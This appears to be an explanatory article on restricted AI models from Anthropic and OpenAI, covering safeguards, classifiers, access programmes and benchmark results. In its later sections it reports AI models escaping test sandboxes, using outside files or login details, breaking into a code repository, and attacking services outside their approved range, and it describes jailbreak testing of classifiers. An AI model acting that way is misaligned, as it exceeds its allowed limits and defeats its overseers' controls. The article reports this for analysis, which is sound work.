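# Restricted and internal-only AI models: who may use them and what is published about them

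## What counts as a restricted model

A restricted AI model is one that its developer has put to use but not offered to the general public. Some restricted models go to approved outsiders, such as security teams that search software for flaws or biologists who work on new drugs. Others stay inside the company, where staff use them for research or measure how dangerous they could be. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers of large language models (programs that produce text and computer code in answer to requests), both offered models that only vetted customers could use. They usually justify such limits by saying that the models' abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. For example, a model that can find flaws in a web browser is as useful to a criminal as to an engineer who wants to fix them.

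### The model and its protections

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further, so developers of restricted models keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests and receive answers. The product customers use contains more than the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI system" for the weights and architecture together with surroundings such as prompts and databases that the model can consult, because these strongly influence what it can do. A developer can change the surroundings for one group of customers without changing the weights.

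Training sets the model's weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to. Post-training teaches it those habits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, followed by post-training to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published "constitution". During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as snapshots, and can branch off versions that receive different training.

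Part of post-training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. These refusals are part of the weights, so to get a model without them the developer has to train it again or leave out that part of the training. A helpful-only model is a version that complies even with harmful requests because it lacks this training. Developers use such versions to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

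System-level safeguards are separate from the model's weights. They include filters and classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a request or an answer falls into a forbidden category, and monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests. The developer can switch them off for some customers and keep them on for others without retraining the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers in the public model Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research and tasks such as writing attack code, and an older Claude model answers instead.

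OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that separates the effects of trained refusals and system-level safeguards. OpenAI measured how often different versions of its models complied with advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary protections in place and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, completed 95.0%. This suggests that nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on these requests came from behavior trained into its weights. OpenAI ran the test itself and used unusually aggressive requests, so the half-point difference is a poor guide to the effect of system-level safeguards in everyday security work, where OpenAI concedes that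 they also block legitimate defenders.

Developers do not always distinguish these layers when they write about "safeguards", so readers have to check which one is meant. In the summary of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but some pages later it writes that the model has "no safeguards". Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The trained refusals evidently still worked, so "no safeguards" can only sensibly refer to the outer layer.

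Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability defined in the developer's safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models as High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI can grade a model before it has a firm finding. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

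Crossing a threshold does not in itself make a model restricted. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same level, High, although Sol is a general-purpose model and only approved customers can use Cyber. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its first restricted model of 2026, from general release because of a judgement about its hacking skills. According to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026), this decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

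Developers use these system cards to report a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Most of the tests in a card are the developer's own, but some come from third-party evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit research organisation. One model can exist in several versions, so it matters which version a result describes. For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic tested Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to see what an ordinary user would encounter.

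### What has changed, and who may use it

The word "restricted" can easily conflate how a model differs from the public version with who may use it, and these vary independently. The developer may have changed the safeguards, the training, or nothing. The model may be available to everyone, or only to approved outsiders, third-party evaluators, or the developer's own staff.

A restricted variant is a version of a model, with different training or safeguards, that only approved users may use. Those users usually get access through a trusted-access programme, in which the developer vets applicants and gives them abilities that it withholds from the public. The term "limited release" concerns only the audience, and means that the developer makes a model available to a selected group outside the company but not to the public. Claude Mythos Preview had a limited release in April 2026, but it was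 not a variant of any public model, since no public version of it existed.

An internal-only model is one that the developer's own staff and systems use but that is not offered to anyone outside. The term differs from internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, that definition would stop applying once the first customer gained access, even if staff went on using the model as before. A more practical definition of internal deployment is putting a model to work inside the company that built it, whether or not a release follows. This covers every internal-only model, as well as many models that later reach the public.

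Five cases show how the two questions combine.

| Model | What the developer changed | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Safeguards; the weights are those of the public Claude Fable 5.2 | Approved outsiders |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Training, for security work and fewer refusals | Approved outsiders |
| GPT-Rosalind | Training, for the life sciences | Approved outsiders |
| A helpful-only snapshot | Training, by leaving out the refusals; safeguards also absent | Staff and some third-party evaluators |
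| An unreleased model used by staff | No public version to compare it with | Staff |

The first two rows have the same audience but differ in whether approved customers get the public model or a different one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a vetted customer gets the public model with fewer blocks. A customer approved for GPT-5.6-Cyber gets different weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical and at first offered it only to selected customers it had already approved.

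GPT-Rosalind is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) calls it "purpose-built" and does not name a public model that it is based on. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a later update that combines the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5 with stronger performance in the life sciences. This suggests that GPT-Rosalind is closely related to OpenAI's general models, though the announcement does not say so explicitly. Whether it counts as a variant or a separate model, its specialisation comes from training, and its users are organisations that have passed a review.

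Some outside evaluators have access to helpful-only snapshots. Anthropic engages evaluators to test versions of a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. Unlike approved customers, they receive a version in order to report on it, and their access may end when the test does.

The first question cannot yet be answered for an unreleased model that staff use, because there is nothing public to compare it with. An early version of Mythos Preview was in this position from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic says it opened the model to internal use, about six weeks before the system card appeared. Such a model may have the same protections as a later public version, or fewer, and an outsider cannot tell which just from knowing that it is internal.

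### Borderline cases

A public model in early preview is a limited release, not a restricted variant, because the limit is temporary and the developer need not have changed the model. OpenAI, for example, issued a system card for GPT-5.6 at the preview stage and planned an updated card for the day the models became generally available. The label "preview" is an unreliable sign, though, because access can stay restricted after the preview ends. OpenAI's *Request access* page for the research preview of GPT-Rosalind called it "a limited release". When that preview ended in September 2026, OpenAI widened the offer from qualified customers in the United States to eligible organisations worldwide, but they still have to apply. The useful test is whether the developer intends to admit the general public when the preview ends.

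Some public models have one ability held back. Anyone may use Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but security teams must apply to Anthropic for the advanced cybersecurity abilities of both. According to OpenAI's instructions for approved users, GPT-6.1 Terra applies its standard safeguards unless the request includes a particular setting, and a toggle in the company's coding app turns on reduced refusals for a request. An approved customer can therefore switch between the public and restricted terms from one request to the next. It is sensible to treat the model as public and the configuration with reduced safeguards as a restricted variant, even though that configuration has no name of its own. The main difference with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 is that Anthropic gave the two configurations separate names.

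A restricted model can also be part of a product that is open to more people. Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security notes that Claude's Enterprise customers can use the service without going through the verification programme for security teams. They benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws, but they cannot send it requests of their own choosing. Mythos 5.2 therefore still counts as restricted if "use" means direct access, which is the sense that matters for misuse.

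An open-weight model that a user has altered is not a restricted model. Anyone can download the published weights, train the refusals away and run the result without outside safeguards. The altered copy may behave much like a helpful-only model, but nobody vets its users and the original developer cannot withdraw it. On the grid, its training has changed and its potential audience is everyone. Such copies still matter to the argument over restricted models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's lower access tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is second-hand and does not measure the disadvantage, but it points to a limit on what any single developer's restrictions can achieve.

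### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

Developers were withholding models for safety reasons before the present programmes began. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given theme. It published a small version but withheld the full model's weights, out of concern that people might use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages, and that November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, for anyone to download. In April 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, so it only had to decide who could use the model. It gave access to a number of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, and published a full system card. Anthropic writes that this was the first time it had done so for a model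 it was not making generally available, and that it considered the model important to document while it developed the next generation and the accompanying safeguards. It eventually released that class of model to the public as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in the riskiest areas.

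## How a restricted variant differs from the public model

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used four methods to produce restricted models. They withheld a whole model, put two levels of safeguards around one model, retrained public models to refuse less, and trained a model for a scientific field. The method determines how far a safety evaluation result for one version applies to another. If two products share the same weights, a finding about the model's own tendencies holds for both, but it may not hold for a version the developer has trained further.

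| Released in 2026 | Restricted model | Nearest public model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | None | No public version |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | GPT-5.4 | Fewer trained refusals, some new skills |
| 16 April | GPT-Rosalind | None named | Training for the life sciences |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | GPT-5.5 | Fewer trained refusals |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Fewer system-level safeguards |
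| 22 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber (full version) | GPT-5.5 | Fewer trained refusals, more skill |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer trained refusals, more skill at some tasks |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fewer system-level safeguards |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | Fewer trained refusals, more skill |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Fewer system-level safeguards |

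### Withholding the whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Everyone else continued to use weaker Claude models.

When Anthropic announced the model's successors in June, it looked back on this decision and wrote that models of this class had reached a threshold at which they present significant risks. It treated withholding the model as temporary, since in April it had hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. The immediate worry was hacking, but Anthropic's later explanation on the Mythos product page also covers biology, and mentions cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as possible results of misuse.

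The hacking results involve both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker make software do something its owner forbids, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. It also found a 27-year-old vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video-processing program FFmpeg, both of which earlier automated tools had missed.

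Defenders can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it, but most attackers need one. The rise from 2 exploits to 181 therefore explains more of Anthropic's caution than the 271 repairs do. Such counts depend on how many attempts each model gets and which of the browser's defences are active, so they are better evidence of a large jump than of its exact size.

Withholding a whole model, rather than filtering it, prevents the public from tricking it, but also denies them its harmless uses. In Anthropic's early data from June on Fable 5, the first public model of this class, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the new safeguards. Before its release, most people had gone about two months without a model of this class, even though the great majority of their work would probably have raised no concern.

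### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. In the system card for version 5, Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one new model. They have the same weights but different classifiers around them. Anthropic expected existing users of Mythos Preview to find Mythos 5 comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

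Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations when the US government lifted export controls on that model. Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models on 1 September and version 5.2 in November.

#### What happens to a risky request

Classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems, check each request to Fable for signs of misuse and for jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its limits. Fable answers with its full ability unless a classifier flags the request. In that case, a weaker model answers instead and the user receives a notice. At launch, the weaker model was always Claude Opus 4.8.

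This fallback is safer than letting Fable answer because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. If the classifier flags an innocent question by mistake, the user still gets a useful answer, so the mistake does less harm than if it had led to a refusal. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag requests more readily.

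By version 5.2, the model that received a flagged request depended on the request's subject. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. The switch is automatic in most Claude applications, but developers who connect their own software to the model have to set it up themselves. Anthropic had a stronger public model by then, Opus 5.5, and presumably kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests because a weaker model would be less help with hacking.

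#### What the classifiers cover

The classifiers for Fable 5 covered three areas, including cybersecurity, where they blocked exploit writing and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic tested this by setting Fable to block flagged requests without passing them to Opus. Fable then made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tests, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.

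In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. For Fable 5, it sent most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8 because it worried that well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which is used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter limited to questions about known weapons could easily miss such a request.

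The third area was distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic was concerned that a copy with nearly the same abilities might reach the public without the safeguards. The revised system card also mentions safeguards on developing frontier language models. In a note on the revision, Anthropic explains that these no longer differ in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards.

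Anthropic can lift the safeguards one subject at a time, so "Mythos" can refer to more than one configuration, and what an approved user can do depends on which safeguards are off. In June, Anthropic planned to give security partners the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards that kept the cybersecurity safeguards. In the launch announcement, Anthropic calls the biologists' configuration Fable 5 with some safeguards removed in one place and Mythos 5 in another.

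#### How well the classifiers hold

Because Fable has the same weights as Mythos, anyone who gets past its classifiers can reach the abilities that Anthropic meant to restrict. Anthropic offered a reward to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. An external partner, which Anthropic does not name, sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests one at a time, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

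In a brief first round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not completed one when Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic accepts that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether this works depends on how long determined attackers keep trying, which tests before a launch can only partly reveal.

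The classifiers also flag harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions triggered them on average. The rate varied widely between users because most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model. A molecular biologist would therefore encounter the safeguards far more often than a novelist, who might never notice them.

Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers. It revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and TechSpot reported a further drop in false alarms in version 5.1. Help Net Security relays early test results from three of Anthropic's applications, in which Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocked requests alone doesn't show this, because a classifier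 that missed more misuse would also block fewer requests.

#### What the gap in scores means

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which models carry out scientific research tasks on a computer. It attributes the gap of 0.7 percentage points to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The two configurations have the same weights, so the gap cannot come from a difference in underlying ability.

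The gap measures how much success the safeguards cost, which is different from how often they intervened. Suppose that they intervened on a share *p* of the tasks. Let *m* be the proportion of those tasks that Mythos solved, and *f* the proportion that Fable's users would still see solved, for example by the fallback model. Then:

gap = *p* × (*m* − *f*)

The safeguards intervened on 0.7% of the test if Mythos solved all the affected tasks and the fallback solved none, and on 2.8% if Mythos solved three quarters of them and the fallback solved half. These proportions are only illustrations, but they show that the true rate of intervention could be several times the 0.7-point gap. Some of that gap may also be noise, because a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and Anthropic's table gives no margin of error.

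The result shows that the safeguards reduce performance only slightly on this mix of scientific tasks. It cannot be extended to biology or hacking, because Anthropic's table gives only the Mythos score for version 5.2 on its two cybersecurity tests and its protein-design test. With the earlier Fable 5, the classifiers in blocking mode stopped all progress on offensive hacking tasks. The difference between the two configurations can therefore be negligible for a physicist but almost total for a network security tester.

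The Mythos name does not mark a fixed level of ability. In the same table, the public model Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. On CVE Rediscovery, in which a model tries to find 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Mythos 5.2 then reached 89.6%. A model considered exceptionally dangerous in September may be less capable by November than a general model with its safeguards removed, which helps to explain why Anthropic also makes security teams apply for the advanced abilities of Opus 5.5.

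Mozilla's experience also suggests that Mythos 5.2 was a real advance. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, told Help Net Security that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Mythos 5.2 nevertheless roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. His comparison is looser than a benchmark because it covers separate scanning campaigns, but the later model had the harder search.

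Shared weights also affect which safety findings carry over between the two versions. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its users, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly. This inference is reasonable because such tendencies come largely from training. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. It used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. By the same reasoning, Fable 5.2 should share most of this improvement. But tests of how much Mythos helps users write exploits are a poor guide to the help Fable users can get, because Fable has classifiers designed to block it.

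### Retraining a model to refuse less

OpenAI makes its restricted security models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected material. The first was GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work. It also has some new abilities, including binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Security teams use this to examine suspected malware.

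OpenAI expected its existing safeguards to be enough for the wide release of its general models, but argued that a model deliberately trained to be more permissive needs tighter control over who can use it. This is because the fine-tuning removes many of the model's own refusals, which classifiers only supplement. If a stranger got into an approved customer's account, the model would refuse far fewer of their requests.

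#### From permissiveness to skill

Comparing the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview with GPT-5.5 comes close to isolating the effect of fewer refusals. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests. The first was for a demonstration of a publicly known flaw, which a defender might use to check that a repair works. With its standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined, or a filter flagged the conversation. For verified defenders, whose requests went through fewer filters, it wrote the demonstration. The second request was to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined this even for verified defenders, but offered to help them check their own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack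 and tested it on a practice server.

OpenAI chose these examples, but they suggest that adjusting the filters can allow ordinary defensive work, and that retraining matters most for requests that look like a real intrusion. OpenAI accordingly recommended GPT-5.5 with adjusted safeguards to most security teams, and intended GPT-5.5-Cyber for those whose authorised work was still refused.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on 22 June, was also more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports higher scores on three tests. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6% against GPT-5.5's 81.8%. On SEC-bench Pro, which requires longer searches through complex software, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. The largest difference, 39.5% against 25.95%, was on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working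 exploit. The full version kept the earlier version's name, so "GPT-5.5-Cyber" can refer to two models with noticeably different abilities.

#### The completion test

By August, many security professionals were complaining that leading models refused too much of their work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also split its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards for cybersecurity, and Daybreak Red offers the specially trained models. In OpenAI's completion test, which also covered the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced hacking requests even without its filters.

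| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters changed so little because GPT-5.6 Sol would complete only 2.0% of the requests even without them. The filters could therefore lower that rate by at most two percentage points. They lowered it by half a point, which means they stopped a quarter of the requests the model would otherwise have completed.

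The filters may well have caught most of the other 98% too, but the model would have refused those requests anyway, so the test does not show that the filters are weak. When two protections overlap, either can look unnecessary if a tester removes only that one.

One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that would bypass a Mac's protections and read private data stored by a web browser. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without its filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, although OpenAI had trained it to be permissive, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber persistently refused requests, and its 57.3% completion rate supports their complaint. OpenAI does not specify whether that figure is for the May preview or the June version, so readers cannot trace the rise to 95.0% to one change in training.

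OpenAI also describes the test as a count of how often a model responds to such requests, so it measures compliance more than skill. A response may still contain code that does not work, so a completion rate of 95% does not mean that GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeds at 95% of advanced attacks.

#### Where the specialised model did worse

In tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym and on a test in which models search current open-source software for new flaws and judge how serious they are. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on two other tests.

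In one of these tests, a model has to find flaws in a body of code and write a good report about them. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol, and OpenAI believes this is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A software maintainer who receives such a report has to do more work before repairing the flaw.

The other, ExploitBench, is a harder version of the exploit-writing task that leaves more of a browser's defences active and gives the model less information about the flaw. With the standard limit of 300 turns, or steps, GPT-5.6 Sol performed best and used fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. When OpenAI raised the limit to 600 turns, GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed the gap but did not overtake Sol. OpenAI notes elsewhere that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, which suggests that the 300-turn limit partly explains its weaker result.

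A restricted model is therefore not necessarily stronger than the public one. An approved customer who needs a thorough report may do better with the public model, and an evaluator who tested only GPT-5.6-Cyber would underestimate what OpenAI's models could do on some tasks.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for unknown flaws in real software. The model found two in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. OpenAI did not give GPT-5.6 Sol the same task, so these substantial finds do not show how much the special training contributed.

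#### GPT-6 Cyber

The results were much less mixed by November. The Vanguard USA, citing the security news outlet CyberScoop, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Without that condition, GPT-6 Cyber could lead simply because Astra refused. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives the example of a test in which GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses in websites and Astra found 32%.

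On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra, on the Daybreak Blue tier, refused all of them. Astra's score of zero therefore doesn't measure its ability. GPT-6 Cyber reportedly failed one task, which would mean the test had only about 20. The similarity to the 95.0% in August is a coincidence, since RemoteExploitBench requires a working exploit and the earlier test counted responses.

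GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Neither score is comparable with the 39.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, because the company had since rebuilt the test in a more secure setting. GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's security models got worse. ETV Bharat also reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, while GPT-5.6 Sol developed exploits for 166 with the same testing system. Those two models differ in both generation and security training, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of either one separately.

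OpenAI had also trained the new model to stay within its instructions. A security tester has permission to attack only some systems, and a permissive model can do damage by attacking others. In tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside the approved range 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Violations therefore fell from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400. The training included a simulation of an incident in the summer, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into an online code repository, so some of the improvement may be specific to similar situations.

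These gains in restraint are separate from the model's willingness to help with attacks. OpenAI made the model both more compliant with its user and more careful about its targets. With Fable and Mythos, by contrast, such a difference in behaviour could come only from the safeguards or instructions around the model. Even if GPT-6 Astra were found to stay within its limits, GPT-6 Cyber would therefore need its own test.

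### Training for a scientific field

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for drug discovery and other biological research. The main aim was to add knowledge, giving the model a deeper understanding of chemistry, genes and proteins and more skill at using scientific databases. The announcement emphasises refusals much less than the announcements for the security models do. It presents GPT-Rosalind as a better scientific assistant, and OpenAI relies on customer checks to guard against misuse.

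The specially trained GPT-Rosalind outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests research skills such as searching the literature and planning experiments. The clearest gain was in designing the steps and materials for copying a piece of DNA, and there was no reported advantage on the other five tasks. OpenAI also claims that GPT-Rosalind leads the models with published scores on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis.

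OpenAI also compared the model with human experts, using 57 earlier scores by specialists. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, supplied unpublished genetic sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The tasks included predicting the function of RNA sequences and creating new ones. GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile in prediction and around the 84th in creation. However, OpenAI used the best of ten submissions from the model. Unless the specialists also had ten attempts, the comparison favors the model, and a scientist who could not tell which submission was best would benefit less.

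Anthropic reached some of the same abilities by removing the biology safeguards from its general model rather than making a separate model for biologists. In the virus-shell test, for which Dyno also supplied the material, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. On a protein-design test in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, without safeguards, 82.6%. General progress can evidently produce a good deal of specialist skill. But the two companies' tests involve different tasks, so they do not show which approach makes the better research assistant.

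This result makes it harder for a developer to restrict biological ability. Keeping the specialised model from the public would be enough if the ability came mainly from special training. But if it also grows as general models improve, the public model needs its own safeguards, as Fable does. Some of GPT-Rosalind's usefulness comes instead from a free OpenAI add-on that connects the company's models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Anyone can use the add-on with OpenAI's public models.

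## Who is given access and who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules of their own trusted-access programmes and judge the applications themselves. Anthropic hand-picked the first users of its Mythos models in April 2026 and let security teams apply for access in October. Between those dates, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users of its newest models. US officials have since helped decide who gets the most sensitive access.

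### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code. Over the next two months other organisations lobbied Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries.

According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included organisations in power, water and healthcare, and many companies and nonprofits that maintain code that others rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

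Choosing partners this way benefits many people besides the partners, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. The approach does not help protect software that only one organisation uses. A town hospital with its own booking system, for example, would probably have been too small to qualify, even if its code had serious flaws.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

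Before October 2026, this programme only loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and everyone it approved had the same level of access. Anthropic then added the Mythos models and created three tiers. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the terms of each tier as of early December. The upper two tiers are for penetration testing, in which a team, called a red team, attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

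| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Penetration testing of power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
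| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Applicants first prove who they are. An individual presents a physical government document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. According to its guidance on identity checks, Anthropic rejects photocopies and digital IDs, and an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

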